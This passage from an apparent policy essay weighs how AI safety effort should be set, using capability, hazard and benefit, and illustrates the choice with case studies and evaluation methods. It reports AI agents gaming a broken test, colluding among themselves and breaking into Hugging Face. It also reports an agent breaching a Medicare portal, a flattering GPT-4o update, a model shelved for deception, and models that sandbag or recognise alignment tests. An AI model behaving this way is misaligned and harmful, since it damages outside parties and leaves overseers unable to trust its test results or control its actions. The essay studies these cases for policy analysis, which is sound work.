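These figures depend on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has shown that safety researchers could make good use of several percent of GDP. The argument for spending much more than today is stronger than the argument for any particular amount. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending far more to guard against catastrophes, even without counting the interests of distant generations.

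### Gan on who should give up compute

Jones measures safety effort in money, but AI developers also have to ration compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares giving safety research more compute by taking it from customers with taking it from research that makes models more capable.

Gan models one company during an 18-month period in which its AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top experts. At full speed, the company has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI. Gan takes that number from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents it as a scenario, not an estimate. A regulator tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible while limiting customers' losses to 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received over the 18 months.

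| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Customers give up a constant share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Capability research gives up a constant share | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| Customers give up more at the start | 50% | Over a third at first, later 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

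Taking compute for safety from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay any new model. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability but also keeps the company longer at each dangerous level. At the allocation in the table's second row, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But it also makes customers wait longer for the finished system and for the compute freed when capability research ends.

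The better source therefore depends on how much customers gain when development finishes. In the baseline case, some of the safety compute should come from capability research if customers could use less than 63.5% of the company's compute by then. Otherwise it should all come from customers. The third row of the table assumes that customers could never use more than 45%. Benefit matters here because customers lose something whichever source the safety compute comes from.

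The answer is sensitive to both the compute figures and how services are valued. If capability research takes more than 63.5% of compute at the outset, it should contribute regardless of what customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which suggests that capability research should be the source. But the 73% also includes free users and internal use. The threshold also depends on how quickly extra service is assumed to lose its value to customers. Changing that assumption moves the threshold to anywhere from 36.5% to well over 100%, and Gan describes it as a choice about how to value services.

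The advice to start early looks more useful. Early safety knowledge reduces all later danger, and customers lose less when models are still weak. Gan finds that the advice could reverse only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period. That could happen if more capable models turn out to be much better at safety research.

Gan also uses minimax regret to test how much a regulator loses by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works. In ten of the 13 cases, safety research does not also advance capability, and the fixed rule comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice a regulator could make with that knowledge. In the other three, safety research does advance capability, and the gap can reach 5.9 points. A regulator would therefore benefit from knowing whether a project presented as safety research also makes models more capable.

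In Gan's model, the regulator starts with a fixed limit on what customers may lose, so the model can't show how large that sacrifice should be. Jones addresses that question for society as a whole, not for one company.

### A minimum share for safety

Some people have proposed or promised a fixed share of resources for safety instead, and Gan lists two cases. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured so far for research on aligning superintelligence. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

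Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest a legal minimum for safety research in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). For example, a company might have to use 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors wouldn't have to judge which research was really about safety, because the company would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so any capability work it hid there would also help its competitors.

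Current spending appears to be much lower. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate for one week. If research and development took three quarters of Anthropic's compute, that 6% would be 4.5% of the total, less than a fifth of the proposed minimum. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't measure total safety effort. For example, a team studying how a small model deceives people may need many researchers but little compute.

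Requiring a minimum share of computing for safety ties safety effort to the size of a company's computing fleet, which is closer to capability than to hazard or benefit. In the standard model, no fixed percentage is right, because the best amount depends on how much harm the next dollar would prevent. But a minimum is easier to check than expected harm, and the proposed minimum would also slow capability research.

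Lifland and colleagues consider compute shares an imperfect proxy for risk. They would prefer to limit risk directly, for example to less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, once independent assessors could enforce the limit. A company that stayed at that limit for Gan's 18 months would run a total risk of about 17%.

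## Where value, capability and hazard come apart

In the economic model, a system's benefit and its expected harm are separate numbers, so a nearly worthless system can be very dangerous. In most AI products, though, benefit, capability and hazard rise together, so it is hard to tell which should determine the amount of safety effort. Cases where one is high and another is low are the most informative.

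### The teddy bear

A real counterpart to the talking bear is Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that FoloToy sold in 2025 and that ran by default on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it and two other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches. It mostly steered away from sexual topics in short chats, but in conversations lasting between ten minutes and an hour it discussed them explicitly and brought up new ones itself. The testers were adults, so this was a near miss rather than a known injury to a child.

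OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low risk for help with weapons and for hacking, so a threshold designed for catastrophes would have required no extra work on the bear. A rule based on hazard would have required a good deal of work, because the users were small children who might look for the matches. Brookings mentions the EU's ban on toys that encourage dangerous behaviour, but that ban might not cover a bear that only answers a question.

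Kumma had some safeguards. OpenAI's policies required developers to "keep minors safe". It also offered them tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its services for violations. But Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers had to use those tools. OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use its own chatbot, yet it let other companies put its models into products for them.

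The other toys did better. Curio's talking rocket refused to answer most of the dangerous questions. Miko 3, a small robot, remembered nothing from one question to the next in its ordinary mode, so it could not drift over a long conversation as Kumma did. The lack of memory makes it a duller companion, but it is a simple safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Even so, Miko 3 told a tester where to find matches when the user's age was set to five.

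OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models, and FoloToy suspended sales of all its products and began a safety audit, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. A year later, Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported that Kumma now ended inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Two other toys failed the new tests, including a plastic bunny sold for children as young as three. Kumma's improvement could have come from better filters, a different model or both. A small toy company was able to make that improvement once its sales were at stake, so a hazard rule would not have required anything impractical.

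The argument also relied on the bear's low value. Live Action quotes PIRG's campaign director contrasting rushing out AI products to cure childhood cancer with rushing out teddy bears that contain chatbots. This is the allowance reading in everyday language. It is a good reason to wait for evidence about how such toys affect children, but it doesn't help a toy maker decide which filters to build. In November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe.

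Selling to different customers can also reduce hazard. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that the first products from OpenAI's partnership with the toy maker Mattel were intended for families and older customers, not for children under 13.

### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, xAI's Grok, to alter photographs of real people. Grok undressed women and children in the photographs on request and posted the results. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including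 some 23,000 that appeared to show children. "At least" is too strong for an estimate from a sample, but the harm would be enormous even if the true number were half as large.

Editing a photograph convincingly is no longer an advanced ability, and no capability threshold in the main company frameworks covers it. Grok was hazardous because xAI had put it on X, where millions of people could use it and there were many photographs of possible victims. X also published the results where the victims' friends and colleagues could see them. The same editor on a graphic designer's laptop would have had far less reach.

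Image editing is useful, but editing a photo to undress a stranger has no value that a regulator should count. Blocking such edits loses almost nothing useful, so even a low estimate of the harm would justify the effort. In January, X limited Grok's image editing to paying subscribers and then said that Grok would stop editing real people into revealing clothes. Five months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform.

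X first responded by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into the company that could lead to a fine of 10% of X's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images. It was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation in mid-October.

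The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create. This hazard rule was in force before Grok made any of these images. Vergnolle argues that it should have helped to prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of existing rules. The EU has since in effect chosen more regulation by banning AI that makes such images, but the ban will need enforcement too.

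The Digital Services Act also measures exposure poorly. Its strongest duties depend on how many users a platform has, but the people whom deepfakes hurt are often not users, and a site with few visitors can still ruin someone's reputation. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that 46 women, about one in six of the female members, were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight members had manipulated images that were online at the time. For 22, a page with their name or portrait linked to a tool for making such images. Most of the harm was on small sites, often offshore, which the strongest duties don't reach.

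### The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, and meant to isolate them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI described as highly persistent.

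Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, so they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had a universal cheat within four hours. But they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help their peers.

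A capability rule would have required more safety effort here if OpenAI had known what the model could do, but the company had underestimated it. Underestimation is a particular danger during capability testing, because a company runs those tests when it doesn't yet know what the model can do. The agents also achieved things together that METR thinks even very long-lived agents of similar ability could not have achieved alone, so a test of one agent would have understated what the group could do.

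A hazard analysis could have made up for some of this. An engineer who asked what thousands of persistent agents might do with impossible tasks and shared infrastructure could have seen a reason to monitor them without predicting the attack on Hugging Face. The test was itself a hazardous use of the model and needed its own safeguards.

The test's value was the information it gave OpenAI, some of which might eventually have made its products safer. Hugging Face, which was attacked, had not agreed to take part. On the allowance reading, such a test justifies very little harm to outsiders.

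METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, so their report is much better evidence of what the agents under investigation did than of which precaution would have stopped them. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller inquiries that also establish which safeguards were active and what in training caused the misbehaviour.

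A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgments seem right, because the harm was small but an agent had entered a government health system without permission, and the people responsible for that system could not check it for damage for about three months because they didn't know about the breach.

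### Keeping models internal

These breaches bear on a proposal to keep the most dangerous models inside the companies that make them. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do this with future frontier models. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Restricting a model to internal use does prevent some harm. Criminals can't misuse a model they can't reach, and the company can switch it off everywhere at once. OpenAI told METR that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was unavailable even to its own researchers. Nobody could recall a model this way once the public had downloaded it.

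But these advantages mostly concern misuse, and no outsider misused the model that attacked Hugging Face. Suppose that releasing a model would lead to $20 million a year of expected harm from misuse and $5 million from what its agents do on their own initiative. Keeping the model internal removes the $20 million, but the company might also give its internal agents permissions that it would never give a customer's agents. If those permissions triple the $5 million, the total falls from $25 million to $15 million. If they raise it tenfold, the total doubles to $50 million, and the company would have done better to release the model with tight permissions.

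Companies have a reason to give internal research agents wide permissions, because these agents are more useful when they can run code and start experiments without asking. Outsiders also learn less about internal failures. A customer whose agent misbehaves can complain publicly, whereas the Australian government had to wait for OpenAI.

When a company keeps a model internal, the public goes without the medical advice or software the model might have provided, but people outside the company still bear part of the risk. Some internal work, such as safety research, does benefit the public. A company that wants to keep a model internal should therefore have to justify each kind of use and the access it requires, as it would for a product.

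### Narrow models with severe hazards

A model can also be much less capable than a frontier chatbot and still pose a severe hazard. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues describe an experiment with AI software that their company used to look for new medicines. The software normally avoided toxic molecules, but for a conference on threats from new technology, they tested whether it could propose toxic ones instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

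The researchers did not make any of the molecules or test the predictions. Making a chemical weapon also takes materials, skill and equipment that the software doesn't provide, so the experiment showed that severe harm was possible but not that it was likely. The researchers had worked in the field for years but, by their own account, had not thought much about misuse before the conference invited them.

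No general measure of capability would have flagged this model, which couldn't write an email. Judging it by its benefit would have wrongly supported light restrictions, because it could find treatments for rare diseases. Only an analysis of possible harms would have suggested controlling who could use the software and checking what they used it for.

Specialised biological models have become much stronger since then. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, its training compute was 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but 22 times the threshold for biological models in President Biden's 2023 order, which was no longer in force by then.

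Evo 2 helps researchers identify mutations that cause disease. Its developers deliberately made it less capable where the hazard was greatest by leaving viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Later in 2025, researchers used models from the same family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. Such viruses don't infect people and might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't cure. But the result is evidence that a specialised model can design a working virus, which is much harder than proposing a molecule.

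Most developers of biological models take fewer precautions. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. These figures come from a study of 57 tools, so they represent 13 and eight tools respectively. Those numbers are too small to support precise percentages, but eight openly available tools with high potential for misuse are enough to be a concern. In a separate survey of 375 tools, only 3% had any safeguards.

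Most biological models have harmless uses, and turning a design into a pathogen still takes expert laboratory work, so the evidence doesn't support treating every such model as an emergency. The greater danger may come from a general-purpose model helping an untrained person use a specialised one, and both could pass under a rule that assessed each model separately.

### The same ability with different tendencies

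On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update barely changed what GPT-4o could do, but it changed how the model tended to respond to users, which could matter more than any improvement in skill to someone in a mental health crisis. A rule tied to capability would have given both versions the same safeguards, whereas a hazard rule that included tendencies and exposure would have required tests for flattery before release. OpenAI's release process had no such tests.

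OpenAI's other tests had looked good. Users in a small trial liked the new version, though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. The company released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. Training had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers in a new way, and OpenAI concluded that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. This is a warning for anyone who wants to match safety effort to benefit, because the worse version was more beneficial when measured by immediate approval.

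OpenAI handled a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, differently. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the model's planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

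OpenAI had already designated an earlier Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. A well-behaved model and a badly behaved one can both be rated Critical, because the rating measures capability, so the company had to judge GPT-6.1 on its tendencies. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests that the obstacle was GPT-6.1's behaviour rather than its level of capability.

Ability and tendency aren't completely separate, since a model needs some skill to deceive anyone, but the two OpenAI cases are the clearest argument against using capability alone to set safety effort. In April 2025 the company had no test for the relevant tendency and found the problem after hundreds of millions of people could use the model. In September 2026 it had tests and found the problem before the model was widely available.

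### When a capability rule requires too much

The opposite error is to burden a safe and valuable use because the model behind it is powerful. The World Health Organization's Africa office, for example, uses Claude to draft situation reports on an Ebola outbreak. If epidemiologists check each draft, the most likely harm is a correctable mistake in a report. But a strict biology filter would interfere with this work because the reports are about a deadly virus.

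Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose sorting AI systems into three tiers, from learning tools that anyone can use anonymously to frontier systems that only vetted organisations can use, with full logging. They would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its purpose and safety record, then place it in the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates.

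A frontier model offered only for education would therefore be in the top tier, because "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands". The World Health Organization would presumably pass the vetting, but a school or the team in Burkina Faso that turned clinic registers into dashboards might find it harder. Toh and Jain warn against using worries about frontier systems to justify locking down systems that pose little risk, but their rule does this whenever a powerful model is used for a modest purpose.

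Still, they are right to distrust declared purposes, because a declaration is easy to make and doesn't limit what a system can do. FoloToy declared that its product was a teddy bear, but this didn't remove any information from GPT-4o. A better rule would ignore declarations and give credit for limits that someone can check, such as a small model, a short memory, a fixed set of tasks or no internet access. The health office could then have lighter filters because the developer knows who is using the model and can see what they use it for, rather than because the office does admirable work.

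None of this weakens the argument for basing a model's protection against theft on its capability, since a thief gets the same model however customers use it.

### Access, permissions and tendencies

A company that builds a simple product on a general-purpose model usually adds instructions and filters to restrict it. These don't remove the model's other abilities, so if they fail, the customer can use all of them. An ordinary toy bear with ten recorded songs can't fail in this way, because it can only play those songs, however long a child talks to it.

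How much harm a system then causes depends on who has access to it, what its permissions allow, and how it tends to behave. Kumma had almost no permissions, but its users were children. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers, and the harm they did depended on which systems they could reach and how persistently they pursued a score. The GPT-4o update changed only how the model tended to behave.

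| Case | Purpose | Relevant ability | Outcome | Safeguards | Basis that called for more effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma, 2025 | Novelty toy | General conversation | Unsafe talk in tests | Supplier's rules, weak filters | Hazard; benefit, as a strict limit |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | Entertainment, image editing | Ordinary photo editing | About three million sexualised images | Inadequate limits on real people's photos | Hazard; benefit, as a strict limit |
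| Hugging Face, 2026 | Internal test | Advanced hacking | Break-in at another company | Isolation that failed, no monitoring | Hazard; capability, if estimated correctly |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Task for an AI agent | Autonomous computer use | Breach with minor direct effects | None that prevented it | Hazard |
| Drug-discovery model, 2022 | Finding medicines | Narrow chemical design | Toxic designs, none made | Researchers kept control | Hazard |
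| GPT-4o update, 2025 | General assistant | Almost unchanged | Flattery, then withdrawal | No release test for flattery | Hazard, through tendency |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | General assistant | Very high | Release shelved | Alignment tests | Hazard, through tendency |
| Ebola reports, 2026 | Public health | Very high | Faster reports | Biology filters | Capability, but more than the use needs |

Hazard appears in every row but the last, partly because it is the broadest of the three. Somebody can nearly always find a hazard that deserved more attention after an accident, but that breadth makes it hard to know where to look beforehand. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for flattery, but flattery was one of hundreds of tendencies it could have tested for. The cases are therefore better evidence that capability and benefit omit relevant factors than that measuring hazard would have prevented each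 failure.

### Possibility and frequency

A sceptic can reply that anyone could assemble a frightening list by picking the failures out of billions of uses. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. We can't tell whether that is a high rate or a very low one without knowing how many tasks its agents carried out over the same period. PIRG's testers also deliberately looked for failures, and most children don't question their teddy bears about knives as the testers did.

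This is a good reply to anyone who wants to set a safety budget from a few incidents, because the budget should depend on expected harm, and that requires knowing how often harm occurs as well as how severe it is. The reply is weaker against the claim that a trivial purpose doesn't guarantee safety, because one counterexample is enough to prove that claim.

Some of the cases do come with rates, but these may not all reflect ordinary use. Carley (2026), in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*, cites an assessment by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that more than a quarter of AI toys' responses were unsuitable for children. If the assessors asked about risky subjects more often than children do, the rate in an ordinary home is lower. The estimate for Grok is closer to real use because it is based on images that Grok made for its users. By that estimate,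 about three million of the 4.6 million images in the period, or 65%, were sexualised, so most of the image generation was misuse.

The Hugging Face figures can support either side, depending on which agents are counted. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, METR found that more than 90% quickly joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 ever used the board, which is 6% even if the total was just 20,000. All the agents launched should be counted when estimating how often such behaviour starts, but the 533 are the right group for estimating how far it spreads after that. An operator who runs tens of thousands of agents at a time has to plan for both, since a few per cent of them were enough to break into another company.

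## What can be measured before harm occurs

METR could count the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face only after the attack. A measure that guides safety effort has to be available before the decision, and someone with no stake in the result should be able to produce or check it.

| | Capability | Hazard and risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After training, usually within weeks | Once someone has settled the use and the access | Mostly after people have used the system |
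| Accuracy | Good for tasks a computer can score, poor near the top of the test | Good for ranking familiar hazards, poor for rare disasters | Good in a controlled trial, poor otherwise |
| Verifiability | An outsider with access can repeat the test | An outsider can check the reasoning, but often not the inputs | An outsider can run a trial |
| Easiest way to game it | Test the model badly | Choose optimistic assumptions | Choose a flattering measure |

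### Why a failed test is weak evidence

In a capability evaluation, the tester has to help the model perform as well as it can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR does this. Staff connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns the results. They adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks until the model stops failing for trivial reasons, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. Afterwards they check whether it ran out of working budget and whether it got any of its scores by cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

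A model that succeeds at a task without cheating has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may also have the ability, because the test setup may be at fault. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks under the old and new systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old one.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model fails a task six times out of six, its true success rate could still be as high as 39% (at the usual 95% confidence level). A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts will fail all six about 94% of the time, but an attacker who can make 500 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

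Like Anthropic, other companies have added safeguards when they couldn't rule out an ability. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* lists several cases from 2025, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and OpenAI's GPT-5, which OpenAI couldn't show was unable to help people make biological weapons. This is sensible for severe harms. But if no test can rule out the ability for any strong model, every strong model gets the same safeguards and the threshold no longer distinguishes between them.

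### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each task, then fits a curve to a model's results. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve has this form:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

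The exponent b determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1 and a horizon of 8 hours, the model would succeed on 89% of one-hour tasks and 11% of 64-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be two hours. These lengths measure difficulty, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

METR has had trouble keeping the test hard enough. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a benchmark can distinguish models only while their scores are in the middle, because a good model and an extremely good one both get 100%. METR's January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. On this suite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from under 3 hours to about 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate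 of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. At this rate, models would go from a week's work to four weeks' work in a little over seven months. The range for Opus 4.6 covers about 13 months of progress at the same rate.

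For the update, METR also tested models' judgment, which a computer can't easily score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff considered none of the designs useful, although METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. This difficulty complicates Anthropic's automated research threshold, because a model that could replace the company's scientists would need judgment as well as coding skill.

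Two reanalyses suggest limits on how far a safety rule could rely on time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A capability threshold depends on the level of the horizon, which is therefore less reliable than the trend.

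Test results can overstate what models do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google report from their own staff's work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of productivity. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal can discard failed attempts and use the one attack that works.

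### Who can check the results

METR has no stake in a high or low score, but it depends on companies for access. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they can't see. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

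Testing at release can also come too late, because a company may have been using the model internally for months. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that, for misalignment, periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising than assessments of one model at release. A periodic assessment can cover internal agents and their permissions as well as the models' abilities.

Tendencies are harder to test than abilities. METR's *Notes* summarise work by Girit, Hariharan and Shor on 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like bait. A model that recognises an alignment test might behave well only because it is being tested, so a good result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

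### How small a risk other industries accept

Risk thresholds are meant to connect these measurements to what people care about. Koessler and colleagues see two advantages in such thresholds besides directness. A regulator can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for biological and hacking risks, and so avoid being strict about one and lax about the other. And a company that states its limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

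A survey of the limits that regulators apply to accidents that kill 1,000 people found that the accepted probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. For the transport of dangerous substances, Britain's Health and Safety Commission treated one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office treated one in a billion as unacceptable and one in 100 billion as acceptable.

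Some of the difference may come from scope, since a limit that covers fewer hazards should be stricter. American rocket launches once had separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast, each 30 in a million. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards combined, which is about the sum of the earlier limits.

Lifland and colleagues use the example of a 1% monthly risk of existential catastrophe, which comes to about 11% a year. That is more than 100,000 times the most lenient of these accepted limits, and the event is far worse.

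Nobody can check such small probabilities by waiting. To be 95% confident that an event's yearly probability is below one in a million, we would need about three million years without the event. For one in 100 billion, we would need about 300 billion years, more than 20 times the age of the universe. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would rule out, with the same confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 26%, and only if the models stayed the same throughout.

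Engineers estimate very low failure rates by combining higher ones that they can test. If three independent barriers each fail once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million. But AI safeguards may not be independent. If one attack in 1,000 uses a trick that defeats all three of a system's filters, the filters fail together about once in 1,000 attacks.

### From a yearly probability to a trigger

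Koessler and colleagues would therefore use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk to accept. It then builds a threat model and uses it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Here is an example with invented numbers:

1. The regulator accepts an added probability of one in 100,000 per year that an AI model leads to a biological attack with at least 1,000 deaths. This is midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the two British figures.
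2. Analysts estimate that two groups a year will try. Without AI, a group has a 10% chance of getting the materials, a 1% chance of then producing the weapon and a 5% chance of then killing 1,000 people with it.
3. The AI model helps only with production. The added yearly probability is then 2 × 0.10 × 0.05 × the rise in the production success rate, or 0.01 × that rise.
4. For the result to stay at or below 0.00001, the rise can be at most 0.001. The trigger is therefore a production success rate of 1.1%, up from 1%.

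Above the trigger, the developer needs safeguards that stop enough of the dangerous help:

| Production success rate with the unprotected model | Share of the added danger that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | None |
| 2% | 90% |
| 11% | 99% |

An experiment would need roughly 85 people in each of two groups to detect a rise from 1% to 11%, but about 163,000 in each to detect a rise from 1% to 1.1%. No company could run the larger experiment, so companies can't wait for proof that a model has reached the trigger. They would have to act on an earlier sign, such as a high score on a written test of laboratory skill, and have safeguards ready by then.

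The 99% figure also needs evidence. If 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% would succeed. Running 300 attacks is easy, but real attackers don't choose attacks at random, because they keep trying whatever seems to work.

The other inputs are no more certain. If 20 groups a year try instead of two, every permitted rise is a tenth as large. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence on attackers. A company also has a reason to choose low numbers. One remedy they suggest is to give each step to different assessors, preferably including outsiders, so that nobody can easily steer the final result.

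The example is still useful because its assumptions are explicit. A critic who thinks 20 groups will try can change one number and recalculate the result. That is much harder when the threshold is just the word "significant".

### Whether companies state a limit

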